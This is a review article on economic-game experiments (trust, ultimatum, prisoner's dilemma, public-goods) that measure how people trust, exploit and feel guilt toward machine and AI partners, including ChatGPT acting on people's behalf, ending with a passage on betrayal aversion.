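# How people trust, punish and are exploited by machine partners in economic games

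## The games and the ways a machine is put into them

Economic games are short interactions with fixed rules, in which each player's earnings depend on every player's choices. Experimental economists run them for real money, usually between anonymous strangers, to measure what questionnaires measure badly, such as whether people trust strangers, which offers they find insulting, and how much they will give up to punish a cheat. Computers have stood in for some of the players since at least the 1960s. March (2019), in *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, collected 90 such experiments. Most of them used the computer to control one side's behaviour while the experimenter observed the other. Newer studies test how people treat the machine itself, whether an algorithm, a robot or a language model (a program trained to produce text), when money is at stake. "Machine partner" here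 means any of these non-human players.

Most of the evidence comes from four games. In each, real people depart from what is predicted for players who care only about their own money.

### The trust game

Two players start with 10 points each. The first, the trustor, may send any part of her 10 to the second, the trustee. The experimenter triples whatever she sends. The trustee then decides how much, if anything, to send back. If she sends all 10, the trustee receives 30, which gives him 40 with his own 10.

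| What happens | Trustor ends with | Trustee ends with | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sends nothing | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| She sends 10, he returns 15 | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| She sends 10, he returns 10 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| She sends 10, he returns nothing | 0 | 40 | 40 |

She gains by trusting him if he returns more than 10 of the 30 points. If he keeps everything, she loses the 10 points she could have kept and ends up 15 points below her outcome in the second row, while he ends up 15 points above his. The pair still has 40 points in total. If she thinks he will return either 15 or nothing, sending gives her more on average than keeping only if she puts the chance of 15 above two in three, because two thirds of 15 is 10. Real people may want better odds than that, and experimenters can ask them for the lowest chance they would accept, called their minimum acceptable probability.

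The prediction for purely selfish players comes from reasoning backwards from the trustee's choice. The trustee would keep everything, so a trustor who foresees this sends nothing, and each player stays at 10 points although they could have had 40 in total.

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, ran the game in this form with $10 for each player, a single round, and a procedure that hid every decision even from the experimenters. The figures here come from EconPort's handbook page of the same name. Of 32 trustors, 30 sent something and five sent the full $10; the average was $5.16. Among the 28 trustees whose partners had sent more than $1, twelve returned a dollar or nothing, and another twelve returned more than their partner had sent. Trustors who sent $5 got back $7.17 on average, and those who sent $10 got back $10.20. On average, trustors lost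 about 50 cents. When the experimenters showed these results to a new group before play, trustors gained $1.10 on average, though with so few pairs the increase in what trustees returned was only marginally significant.

Later experiments have not shown trust to be a better investment. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. From their data, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, take a mean return of 37.2% of what the trustee received. At that rate, a trustor who sends 10 points, which are tripled to 30, gets back about 11. Not every replication used tripling, so the comparison is inexact, but 37.2% is very near the third needed to break even when the money is tripled. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, cite the economist Colin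 Camerer's judgement that a return to trust of around zero is fairly robust. They infer that if people saw the game purely as an investment under uncertainty, they would keep making bad investments.

### What the transfers measure

In this literature, trust is the act of putting money where another player can take it. Researchers usually measure trust by the amount the trustor sends, and trustworthiness by the share of the tripled money the trustee returns. Defection means choosing what benefits oneself at the expense of a partner who cooperated or trusted, which for a trustee means keeping the money.

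The amount sent and the amount returned can each reflect more than one motive. A trustor may send money because she expects it back, or because she likes the thought of a stranger receiving three dollars for each one she gives up. Economists call the second kind of motive a social preference, which means caring about what others receive, or about fairness, as well as one's own payoff. The trustee may return money out of reciprocity, which means answering a kind act with kindness, or an unkind act with harm, at some cost to oneself. He may also return it out of generosity that he would have shown anyway.

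*Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) describes how the economist James Cox separated trust and trustworthiness from generosity. One group played the ordinary trust game. In a second group, the money trustors sent was still tripled, but the other player could send nothing back, so trustors had no return to expect. In a third group, trustees had the same money as those in the ordinary game, but no trustor had chosen to send it, so they had no kindness to repay. Trustors sent $5.97 on average in the ordinary game and $3.63 when no return was possible. Trustees gave $4.94 in the ordinary game and $2.06 when nobody had trusted them. Generosity could therefore account for around 60% of what trustors sent in the ordinary game and around 40% of what trustees gave.

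This matters a great deal when the partner is a machine, because a person may well expect a program to return money yet have no wish to be generous to it. She would then send less even if her trust, in the strict sense, had not changed.

### Three more games

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum, say 100 points, with a responder. If the responder accepts, both get the proposed shares, and if the responder rejects, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, so a selfish proposer should offer the smallest amount the rules allow. But Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% of the sum on average and responders rejected 16% of offers. *Social preferences across different populations*, another meta-analysis, reports that most responders reject offers of 20% of the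 sum or less.

Rejecting an offer is the simplest case of costly punishment, which means giving up one's own money to reduce the payoff of someone who behaved badly. A responder who refuses 20 points out of 100 gives up 20 to deprive the proposer of 80. The proposer's motive is harder to identify, since she may offer 40 because she is fair or because she fears a refusal. Experimenters check this with the dictator game, in which the second player cannot refuse. Dictators still give something, as Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi note, so fear of refusal does not fully explain generous offers.

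In the prisoner's dilemma both players choose at the same moment, and each either cooperates or defects. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, used payoffs like these:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A 500, B 500 | A 90, B 600 |
| A defects | A 600, B 90 | A 200, B 200 |

If B cooperates, A earns 600 by defecting and 500 by cooperating. If B defects, A earns 200 by defecting and 90 by cooperating. Defection is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so two selfish players finish with 200 each when they could have had 500. Yet 49% of the students who played this version cooperated, as did about 60% of the online workers. Across eight payoff tables and three samples, the cooperation rate ranged from 28% to 64%, and it depended most consistently on how much more mutual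 cooperation paid than mutual defection. A cooperation rate of 45% towards a machine could therefore be high or low, depending on the payoffs and the players. Researchers can tell which only if a comparison group plays the same table with human partners.

The public-goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Suppose four players have 20 points each and decide how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among them. Each point a player contributes returns only 0.4 to that player, so a selfish player contributes nothing. If all four do this, each ends with 20, compared with 32 if all four contribute everything. A player who keeps her 20 while the other three contribute fully does best, ending with 44 to their 24. People usually contribute something anyway, and economists have argued over whether they do so out of kindness or because they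 misunderstand the game. Some experimenters add a second stage in which players see what the others gave and can pay to reduce someone's earnings. *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?*, a meta-analysis of 511 American studies of these last two games, finds more cooperation where sanctions were available and where players could talk to each other.

### What the machine does

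"Playing against a computer" has meant very different things. In about half of the studies in March's review, the computer played the equilibrium strategy, the one that theory prescribes for the game. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, that would mean always defecting. Other studies used a different kind of fixed script, such as cooperating with a set probability whatever happens.

A script can also respond to the participant's moves. The best-known example is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the participant's previous move. A learning algorithm adjusts its strategy based on its results so far, so two participants in the same experiment may face partners with different strategies.

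Another approach has the computer replay choices that people made in an earlier session, either one person's whole sequence or random draws from everyone's choices. This matches the machine's behavior to human behavior, at least on average, and is the most useful tool for comparing the two kinds of partner.

Language models fit none of these patterns well. Nobody writes their strategy in advance, and it differs from model to model. Yan and colleagues tested 20 models between November 2025 and January 2026. They showed each model five past transactions from a trust game, asked what share a trustee would return next, generated new transactions from the answer and repeated this until the answers settled. GPT-4.1's answers settled close to the human pattern. Those of GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast settled lower, and those of a few others, such as Qwen2.5-72B, had two separate peaks. The answers are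 mainly predictions about trustees in general, although GPT-4.1's also tracked fairly well what it returned when it played the trustee itself. Results from an experiment with a language model therefore apply to that model under that prompt, and may not carry over to the next release.

A language model may also act on behalf of another person, so that the participant still faces a human, but through a machine. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) reports on research led by Fabian Dvorak of the University of Konstanz into how people respond to this arrangement.

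### What people know about it

Participants react to what they believe they are facing, so the instructions they receive matter as much as the machine's program. In most of the studies March reviewed, researchers explained the computer's strategy in detail. In some, they gave only a hint, such as that the machine would try to make as much money as possible, and in others they said only that a computer was present.

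People who are given full information about the computer's strategy may take it for a recommendation and copy it. Full information can also change the game. In an influential public-goods experiment by Daniel Houser and Robert Kurzban, participants were told before each decision what the computers in their group were about to contribute. They didn't have to guess, whereas people with human partners had to decide without knowing what their partners would contribute.

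Studies also differ in whether they tell participants the truth about their partner. The easiest way to isolate the effect of the word "computer" is to give everyone the same program as a partner and tell half of them that it is a person. Experimental economics has a strong norm against such deception, partly because participants who suspect a trick start playing against the experimenter. March left deceptive studies out of his review. The honest alternative is to have the machine replay human choices and tell participants that it does.

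How much the label can affect a participant's choices depends on the number of rounds. In a single round, she has only the label and her own expectations to go on, unless her partner moves first. Over many rounds, she sees what the partner does and can reward or punish it, and cooperating now may earn her more in later rounds. A finding from one-shot games may therefore not hold over twenty rounds.

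The last choice is what to tell participants about who receives the machine's earnings. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reviews the instructions of 160 studies and finds that 132 gave participants no information about this. Fourteen presented the machine as earning the money itself, and five stated that nobody would get it. Only nine named a human beneficiary, a real person who receives what the machine earns. This person was the programmer in two studies and someone uninvolved in seven.

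In the trust game with a machine as trustor and a person as trustee, the trustee might hold 40 points and have the option to return 15. If nobody collects the machine's points, those 15 would go back into the experimenter's budget, so keeping them hardly betrays anyone. If another participant collects them, she is taking that participant's money by keeping them. The screen can look the same in both cases, but people share more when they know that a person benefits.

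### Keeping the label apart from the conduct

A label effect is a change in behaviour caused by being told that the partner is a machine, with the partner's conduct held constant. A reaction to conduct is a change caused by what the partner does, however it is labelled. Many comparisons between human and machine partners mix the two, which can make an effect appear to go in the wrong direction.

The machine penalty is the shortfall in people's cooperation with a machine compared with a human partner. An experiment can miss it if the machine and the human play differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people cooperate in 50% of rounds when they play each other, and in 60% when they play a tit-for-tat program and are told it is a machine. A third group plays the same program but is told it is a person, and cooperates in 75%. The program's behavior raised cooperation by 25 points, and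 the machine label lowered it by 15. An experimenter who ran only the first two groups would report the opposite of a machine penalty and miss the label's negative effect.

March reports that in early prisoner's dilemma experiments, computers playing strategies like tit for tat drew considerably more cooperation from people than people drew from each other. In contrast, the meta-analysis *Trust games* found that people sent less to a simulated counterpart than to a real one, but a comparison across studies cannot show whether they disliked the label, expected worse conduct or saw no point in enriching a program. Public-goods experiments also leave the cause unclear. Contributions fall by about half when computers replace the other players, but in the typical design the computers' moves are fixed in advance and nobody receives their earnings, so participants lose both the chance to influence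 the other players and the chance to benefit them.

Even a clean label effect can arise either because people expect a machine to behave differently or because they care less about what happens to it. The order of moves helps to separate these explanations. Both can affect a trustor, who has to guess what her partner will do. A trustee, or a responder with an offer in front of him, moves last in a one-shot game and has nothing to guess. If he treats a machine differently from a person after the same opening move, his expectations about its next move cannot be the reason.

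### A computer that draws lots

Some experiments use the word "computer" for a device that only picks an outcome at random. For example, a trustor may be told that the computer will return 15 points with a 40% chance and nothing otherwise. The program doesn't respond to her choice and has no objective that her loss would serve, so if she loses, it is bad luck. A partner counts as an agent in the sense that matters for these games only if its move depends on hers and it could have honoured her trust when it did not.

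People seem to treat a trustee differently from a known distribution of outcomes. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe an experiment in which a standard measure of risk attitudes predicted people's choices when a known distribution replaced the trustee, but not what they sent to an actual trustee. March makes the same distinction, excluding experiments in which chance moves turn the game into an individual decision.

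Random draws from past human choices are hard to classify as either a human or a machine partner. A person made each choice, but while playing with someone else, and the program picks among the choices at random. Some participants may think of this as a lottery, others as a person from an earlier session, and others as a machine that makes its own decisions. Such a draw is an excellent control because it offers the same odds as a human partner, but how people respond to it is weak evidence about trust in algorithms.

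A language model that reads the transfer and works out a reply is a different case, whether or not it has intentions. Yan and colleagues argue that handing a task to an AI system already fits the game's definition of trust, since the user voluntarily takes a risk based on a belief about how the system will behave. To test whether people fear betrayal by such a system, and not just a bad outcome, an experimenter needs to compare it with a lottery that has the same odds.

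## One-shot games and the exploitation of cooperative machines

A person who distrusts a machine may defect to protect herself, because she expects it to defect too. Another person may expect the machine to cooperate and exploit it by defecting to earn more money. Both motives produce the same move in a prisoner's dilemma, so a low cooperation rate with machines does not show whether people distrust them or exploit them.

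In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the motives in nine one-shot experiments with 1,975 people in the United States. The title refers to a pattern in which people expect a machine to cooperate but defect against it more often than they would against a person.

Each participant played one game once, for a bonus of up to $2. Some were paired with another participant and others with an AI, which the instructions described as "software that makes its own choices". The researchers did not deceive participants. They first recorded how often people cooperated with each other in each game, then programmed the AI to cooperate with the same probability. In most experiments, the instructions added that the AI was meant to be sensitive to outcomes much as people are.

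### Four standard games

In these experiments' trust game, each player had two choices. The first mover could stop, which gave both players 30 points, or trust the second mover. If trusted, the second mover chose between 70 points for each player and 100 for himself with nothing for his partner.

The prisoner's dilemma used the same numbers with simultaneous moves: 70 each for mutual cooperation, 30 each for mutual defection, and 100 against 0 when only one player defected. Chicken differed in that mutual defection was the worst outcome and gave both players nothing, while a lone cooperator still got 20. In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation gave each player 100, and a defector got 50 whatever the partner did. A player who defected on a cooperator therefore finished ahead of the partner but earned 50 points less than by cooperating.

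Before they learned the outcome, participants also predicted what their partner would do.

| Game and role | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with the AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first mover | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second mover | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
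| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

The strongest evidence is in the second row. Second movers had already seen their partner cooperate, so distrust cannot explain why 75% shared with a person and only 34% with the AI. First movers had no chance to exploit anyone, since trusting pays only if the partner reciprocates, and they trusted the AI at least as readily as they trusted people.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the argument depends on what participants said they expected. Among those who predicted cooperation, 71% cooperated with a person and 54% with the AI. Among those who predicted defection, the rates calculated from the published counts were 17% and 16%. Almost all of the difference therefore comes from people who thought the AI would cooperate. If participants had expected cooperation from the AI as often as from people, and otherwise acted the same, cooperation with the AI would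 have risen only from 36% to about 38%.

The researchers did not pay participants for the accuracy of these predictions, because a player can use a paid prediction as insurance by cooperating while betting that the partner will defect. But when predictions are unpaid, someone who has decided to defect may say that she expects her partner to defect so that she feels justified. That would make exploitation look like distrust, so it would not produce the pattern that Karpus and colleagues found.

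Karpus and colleagues included the stag hunt to test whether people simply want to beat a machine. If so, they should defect against it even at a cost to themselves. Few did: 86% of participants cooperated with a person and 80% with the AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among participants who expected their partner to cooperate, however, 98% cooperated with a person and 91% with the AI. Karpus and colleagues attribute this gap to participants being less sure of their predictions about the AI, which amounts to mild distrust.

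The results for the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, the other two simultaneous games, are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The researchers used one-sided tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction. With two-sided tests, both differences would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold. The result for second movers in the trust game would pass any common threshold.

Four further experiments, with 636 participants, repeated the trust game and Chicken with new descriptions of the AI. Participants again exploited the AI in the trust game. In Chicken, more people cooperated with the AI than before, which the researchers attribute partly to weaker exploitation and partly to greater caution and goodwill during the pandemic. All 636 participants faced an AI, so the comparison with human partners relies on data from a year earlier.

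### Repaying kindness, and feeling guilty

A first mover in the trust game hopes to profit from trusting, so a second mover who keeps everything can tell himself he owes no gratitude. The researchers designed the Reciprocity game for their ninth experiment to remove this excuse. Player one can stop or pass the move to player two. Player two can then stop or pass it back, but passing it back can never earn her more than stopping. If she passes it back, player one chooses between two stars for each player and four stars for himself with none for her. Each star is worth 50 cents.

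Passing the move back is therefore kind but risky. Player one's first move also shows what he expects, because passing makes sense only if he thinks player two will be kind. In this role, 86% of people passed with a human partner and 91% with the AI. When player two passed the move back, 43% of those facing a person shared the stars, compared with 22% of those facing the AI. Most people took everything even with a human partner, but the AI label roughly halved the rate of sharing. About 50 people in each condition reached this last decision, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

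Participants rated their feelings afterwards. Those who had taken all four stars from a kind AI felt much less guilty than those who had taken them from a kind person. Guilt differed more between AI and human partners than any other feeling in the nine experiments. The finding matches the title of an earlier paper by de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, *People Don't Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines* (2016).

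Guilt could plausibly discourage people from exploiting machines, but guilt ratings collected afterwards cannot show that it did. A better test would compare how much people exploit machines in populations that differ in how guilty they feel towards them.

### Japan and the United States

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) compared American data from 2019 with new data from Japan. They ran the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan in the summer of 2021, using translated instructions and similar stakes. They had predicted that people in Japan would exploit machines too, though possibly less than Americans did.

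Second movers in Japan shared with 66% of human partners and 56% of AI partners, compared with 75% and 34% in the United States. In the prisoner's dilemma, people in Japan cooperated at nearly the same rate with humans and AI, 41% or 42%. Higher expectations of the AI cannot explain why second movers in Japan treated it better than Americans did, because fewer of them expected it to cooperate (70%, compared with 83% in the United States).

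Feelings differed in the same direction. On a scale from 0 to 6, people in Japan who had exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, and Americans rated theirs at 0.7. People in Japan felt much the same whether they had exploited a person or a machine, while Americans felt bad only about exploiting people. The researchers had no hypotheses about emotions and treat these results as exploratory, but the results fit the idea that guilt restrains people.

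The paper's data support the claim that exploitation is weaker in Japan, but not its description of exploitation as absent there. When Karpus and colleagues pooled both games, counting second movers and those who expected cooperation, 69% cooperated with people and 61% with the AI. That gap is not statistically significant, but it is in the usual direction, and a sample of this size could easily miss a real effect of eight points. The difference between the countries is significant in the pooled data and in the trust game, but not in the prisoner's dilemma alone.

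Researchers have long speculated about Japanese animism, the belief that objects can have souls, and the friendlier place of robots in Japanese culture. But surveys have given mixed results on whether people in Japan see robots more favourably than people in Western countries do. The experiment does not test the cultural explanation, because it measures culture only by the country where a participant lives.

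### Exploitation behind equal cooperation rates

Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, found that the overall cooperation rate barely changed. Their 402 participants in the United Kingdom played one-shot prisoner's dilemmas against a series of partners. An on-screen label presented each partner as a human or an AI bot, and as male, female, non-binary or of no gender.

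Participants cooperated with 50.7% of human-labelled partners and 47.8% of AI-labelled ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They also predicted what their partners would do. When participants defected, they had expected the partner to cooperate in 29.9% of cases with human-labelled partners and 41.1% with AI-labelled ones.

Multiplying these figures gives each motive's share of all choices. With human partners, about 15% of choices were exploitation and 35% were defections against a partner the participant expected to defect. With AI partners, the shares were about 21% and 31%. People distrusted the AI slightly less and exploited it more, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. If the researchers had recorded only the choices, they might have concluded that the AI label made no difference.

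Gender labels affected cooperation more than the AI label did. Participants cooperated most with partners labelled female (58.6%) and least with those labelled male (39.7%). Most participants who defected against male-labelled partners expected the partner to defect too. Close to half of the defections against female-labelled partners were exploitation, and this share was highest when the partner was a female-labelled AI. Cooperation differed significantly between human and AI partners only when they were labelled female (62.2% with humans and 55.0% with AI).

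Cooperation also varied with the participants' own gender. Women cooperated at nearly the same rate with humans (52.9%) and AI (51.9%). Men cooperated less with AI (42.7%) than with humans (47.9%), and exploitation accounted for the difference.

Bazazi and colleagues suggest that the gender labels made the AI seem more human, which would explain why their overall gap was smaller than in earlier studies. This remains a guess because they did not run a version without the labels. If they are right, people show an AI with a humanlike label some of the goodwill, and also the prejudices, that they show each other.

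### Whether anyone loses

One objection to most of this evidence is that the machine's losses may harm no one. In their standard instructions, Karpus and colleagues told participants that their own points would be converted into money but did not say what would happen to the AI's points. If nobody collects those points, a second mover who keeps everything exploits no one, and researchers would instead need to explain why 34% shared.

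The researchers grant that defecting on a machine without feelings may often be rational. As a partial answer, they told participants in two of the four replications that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented, and people still exploited it in the trust game. But an unnamed institution is easy to take money from, and the researchers acknowledge that it is no substitute for a particular person who would lose money.

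De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch had found earlier, in *Social Categorization and Cooperation between Humans and Computers*, that people gave more money to a human than to a computer. To learn why, an experimenter has to vary who ends up with the computer's money. Von Schenk and colleagues, whose review showed that experimenters rarely tell participants who receives it, varied the recipient in an experiment with 1,198 people, of whom 899 made decisions and the rest mostly collected earnings.

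Decision makers chose 30 times between two ways of dividing money with a partner, one of which paid them more. Some played a dictator game. Others played a game in which the partner first decided whether to let them choose, a decision that could be kind or unkind. The partner was either a person or a machine, and the machine conditions differed only in what the instructions disclosed about the machine's earnings.

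| Partner, and who receives its earnings | Rate of sharing |
|---|---|
| A fellow participant | 29.9% |
| A machine; an uninvolved participant is paid | 24.3% |
| A machine; its programmer is paid | 23.5% |
| A machine; no information | 14.5% |
| A machine; the machine keeps the earnings | 13.4% |
| A machine; nobody is paid | 9.4% |

Sharing was about 15 points lower when the partner was a machine with no stated beneficiary than when it was a fellow participant. Naming a human beneficiary recovered nine or ten of those points, which suggests that roughly three fifths of the gap arises because participants see no person who would lose. The remaining six points or so are harder to excuse, since a real person goes without the money in either case. Participants shared no more when the beneficiary was the machine's programmer than when it was an uninvolved participant. That comparison is imperfect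 because the programmer was one of the experimenters and the money returned to the research budget.

The strength of this concern can be estimated with a model of the choices. Ignoring reciprocity, the model defines the satisfaction of a participant who is ahead of her partner as (1 − β) times her own payoff plus β times the partner's, so a larger β means she cares more about the partner's payoff. With a human partner, β was estimated at 0.35, which means she would give up a little over 50 pence to raise the partner's payoff by £1. When the partner was a machine whose earnings went to a human, β was about 0.25, or just over 30 pence. When no human received the machine's earnings, or the instructions did not mention them, β was close to zero and the tendency to repay kindness also disappeared.

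In the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, 9.4% shared although nobody would be paid. Nielsen, Thielmann and colleagues (2022) note in *Sharing Money With Humans Versus Computers* that giving money to a computer might suggest that players are confused, which would cast doubt on generosity between people as well. Some of the 9.4% seem to have shared because they preferred the larger total. When no human benefited and the generous option did not increase the total, only 3% to 5% chose it, and confusion is a likely reason for those choices.

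Participants also seem to fill gaps in the instructions to suit themselves. Among decision makers who had received no information about the machine's earnings, 41.9% said afterwards that nobody would be paid, a belief that makes it easier to keep the money. The researchers showed the same instructions to 150 other people who had no money at stake, and only 18.2% thought so. These outsiders were more likely than the decision makers to think that the experimenter kept the money (21.4% against 3.8%).

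The standard version of the American trust game also left the machine's earnings unexplained. Some of the second movers who kept 100 points probably believed, or preferred to believe, that no one would lose out. The 41-point gap is therefore a poor guide to how people would treat a machine that visibly works for someone.

### When ChatGPT plays for a real person

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) studies language models acting on someone's behalf, as they often do in everyday use. Of the 3,552 participants, 2,905 played five games in which ChatGPT might decide for the other player, who still received the resulting payoff. The other 647 tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones. The researchers collected ChatGPT's answers in advance, using the version from the end of January 2023.

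In the conditions where ChatGPT's involvement was visible, each participant made every decision twice, once for the case where the other person decided and once for the case where ChatGPT decided for that person. This let the researchers compare how each of these roughly 1,900 participants treated ChatGPT with how they treated a human.

| Decision | When a person decides | When ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
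| Trustor sends 2 units, which are tripled | 74% | 62% |
| Amount the trustee returns, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperation in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Choosing the most popular option in a coordination game | 69% | 60% |
| Offer in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Lowest offer a responder accepts, out of 10 | 4.12 | 4.17 |

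Every difference is statistically significant, though the last is tiny. An index that combines the decisions by their effect on payoffs fell from 0.69 to 0.65 when ChatGPT took over at random. So people treat the other side worse when a machine decides for it, even when a real person bears the loss, and the lack of a human victim cannot be the whole explanation.

The trustee's decision is the closest match to that of the American second movers, because both respond to a partner who has already trusted them. Trustees returned 8% less when ChatGPT had made the trusting move, whereas the American second movers shared with the AI less than half as often as with a person. The designs differ too much for an exact comparison, especially because trustees could choose any amount from 0 to 6 while the American players had to share fairly or keep everything. Even so, the smaller effect among trustees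 is consistent with von Schenk and colleagues' finding that most of the harsher treatment disappears when players know a human will benefit.

Participants rated their concern for equality at 3.26 out of 4 when a person made the decision and 2.99 when ChatGPT made it for that person, which fits the smaller returns and lower offers. Players seem to feel more distant from the person who will be paid when a machine decides for that person, although Dvorak and colleagues do not claim to have identified the mechanism.

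The coordination game points to a different cause. Both players pick one of five planets and earn 5 units if they match and 2 if they do not. Neither player can exploit the other, so participants who move away from the popular choice must be unsure what ChatGPT will pick.

Participants' generosity towards ChatGPT's side was statistically the same whether the other person had chosen to hand over the decision or a random draw had done it. Some participants answered seven questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred selfishness or altruism, and ChatGPT received the answers in its instructions. Their partners treated this tailored ChatGPT no better and doubted that it represented the person adequately.

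Some of the caution was justified, because ChatGPT rarely picked the popular planet and returned little as a trustee. But it always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, so people who held back in the stag hunt gave up money. They could not learn this because the researchers gave no feedback between games. When participants could not tell whether ChatGPT or a person was deciding, they behaved as they did towards people.

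### What people expect of a machine

The two large studies seem to disagree about trust. In one, American first movers trusted the AI slightly more often than they trusted a person, 78% against 74%. In the experiment with ChatGPT, trust fell from 74% to 62%. Perhaps people used to expect machines to cooperate and now expect language models to be selfish.

People's own ratings show a less sharp contrast. After the games, Dvorak and colleagues asked participants to rate how trustworthy and cooperative each kind of decision maker was, from 0 to 4. Humans averaged 2.25 and ChatGPT 2.08, both just above the middle of the scale. People had slightly less confidence in ChatGPT than in each other, but their ratings do not suggest that they expected it to be selfish.

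The earlier experiments also could not have ruled out a difference of that size. In a rough check using the published counts, 65% of the first movers and players in the three simultaneous games expected a person to cooperate, and 64% expected the AI to. The margin of error on that difference is about seven percentage points either way. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, the share expecting cooperation was seven points lower for the AI than for a person. These data could therefore miss moderate distrust that a within-subject comparison of 1,900 people would easily detect.

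The designs differ in ways that probably widened the gap as well:

- The American participants saw one kind of partner. Those who met ChatGPT had to give separate answers for a human and a machine, which draws attention to the contrast and may suggest that the answers ought to differ.
- Most of the American instructions likened the AI's sensitivity to outcomes to that of people. This cannot be the whole explanation, because expectations stayed as high in the replications that left the sentence out.
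- ChatGPT was a named product, and the researchers showed examples of its output before play. "AI" in 2019 could mean whatever a participant imagined.
- The American study asked for a prediction of one move in one game. The ratings of ChatGPT were general impressions that people gave after all their decisions, and some may have been justifying choices they had already made.

No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. The results from second movers and trustees are stronger evidence of exploitation, because neither group had to predict what their partner would do and both gave less to a machine than to a human.

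A small experiment suggests that people may expect skill from a language model more than they expect kindness or selfishness. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a guessing game in April 2024. Three players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever's number is closest to two thirds of the average wins £3. If everyone expects the others to reason this through, each has reason to pick a lower number, until all choose zero. A low number is therefore a sign that a player expects her opponents to reason carefully.

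The students chose 29 on average against two other students and 23 against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The share who chose zero rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. All of them played against the humans first, so practice may account for part of the change. In the three sessions where they had already played several rounds before the human game used in the comparison, the difference in averages was only about four points and not statistically significant.

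Of the 11 students who chose zero against the models, six said the models would reason their way to zero. Four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone would share the prize. The word "cooperation" in the title is based on these four explanations, although cooperating does not increase the prize in this game. Both models guessed 50, so they had done very little of the reasoning the students expected. Any guess below 50 would have beaten them.

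Expecting a language model to be skilled could make a player trust it more or less. A player who thinks the model will work out the selfish optimum should expect it to defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and to keep the money as a trustee, while one who thinks its developers trained it to be helpful should expect it to cooperate and return money. The students faced models that are now several generations old, and users have since had much more experience on which to base their expectations.

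## Experiments that isolate the fear of betrayal

A trustor can lose the same amount of money because the trustee keeps it or because a lottery goes against her, but being cheated may hurt in a way that bad luck does not. Betrayal aversion means being less willing to take a risk when the loss would come from another agent's breach of trust than when it would come from chance. If people fear betrayal by other people more than betrayal by machines, they could trust a machine more readily than a person even when they think the two are equally reliable.

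Comparing a trust game with a lottery is not enough to detect a fear of betrayal. A trustor may refuse to trust because she expects strangers to cheat, dislikes any risk, or does not want the trustee to have the money. Much of the design work in these experiments goes into removing these other motives.

### Asking people for their threshold

*Trust, risk and betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004) introduced the standard method. In its trust game, the trustor can either take a certain payoff of 10 points for each player or trust the trustee. The trustee can then honour that trust, which gives each player 15 points, or betray it, which gives the trustee 22 and the trustor 8.

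Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked trustors for their minimum acceptable probability, here the lowest chance of meeting an honest trustee at which they would take the risk, rather than whether they would trust. If the chance is p, trusting earns a trustor 15p + 8(1 − p) on average, or 8 + 7p. If she cares only about her average earnings, her threshold is where this equals the certain 10, at p = 2/7, or about 29%. Someone who dislikes risk will ask for more than 29%. But if risk is all that concerns her, she should ask for the same chance whether a person or a lottery settles the outcome.

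The trustor has a reason to state her true threshold. The trustees choose in advance, and the researchers calculate the share who honour trust. If that share is at or above her threshold, she trusts, and her payoff depends on her own trustee's choice. Otherwise both players get 10. If she would accept 40% but writes 60%, and the true share is 50%, she gets the certain 10 even though she would have preferred to trust. If she writes too low a number, she may have to take a gamble she does not want. In principle, her answer does not depend on how trustworthy she thinks strangers are, because she states the odds she needs rather than the odds she expects.

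Two further versions replace the trustee's choice with a random draw. In the risky dictator game, a second person still receives the trustee's payoff, while the plain lottery has no second person. The table shows the average thresholds of the American participants. *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2011) quotes the figures for the trust game and the lottery. The figure for the risky dictator game follows from the differences reported in *Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008).

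| Version | Who or what decides | Second person paid | Average threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game | The trustee | Yes | 54% |
| Risky dictator game | Chance | Yes | 32% |
| Lottery | Chance | No | 37% |

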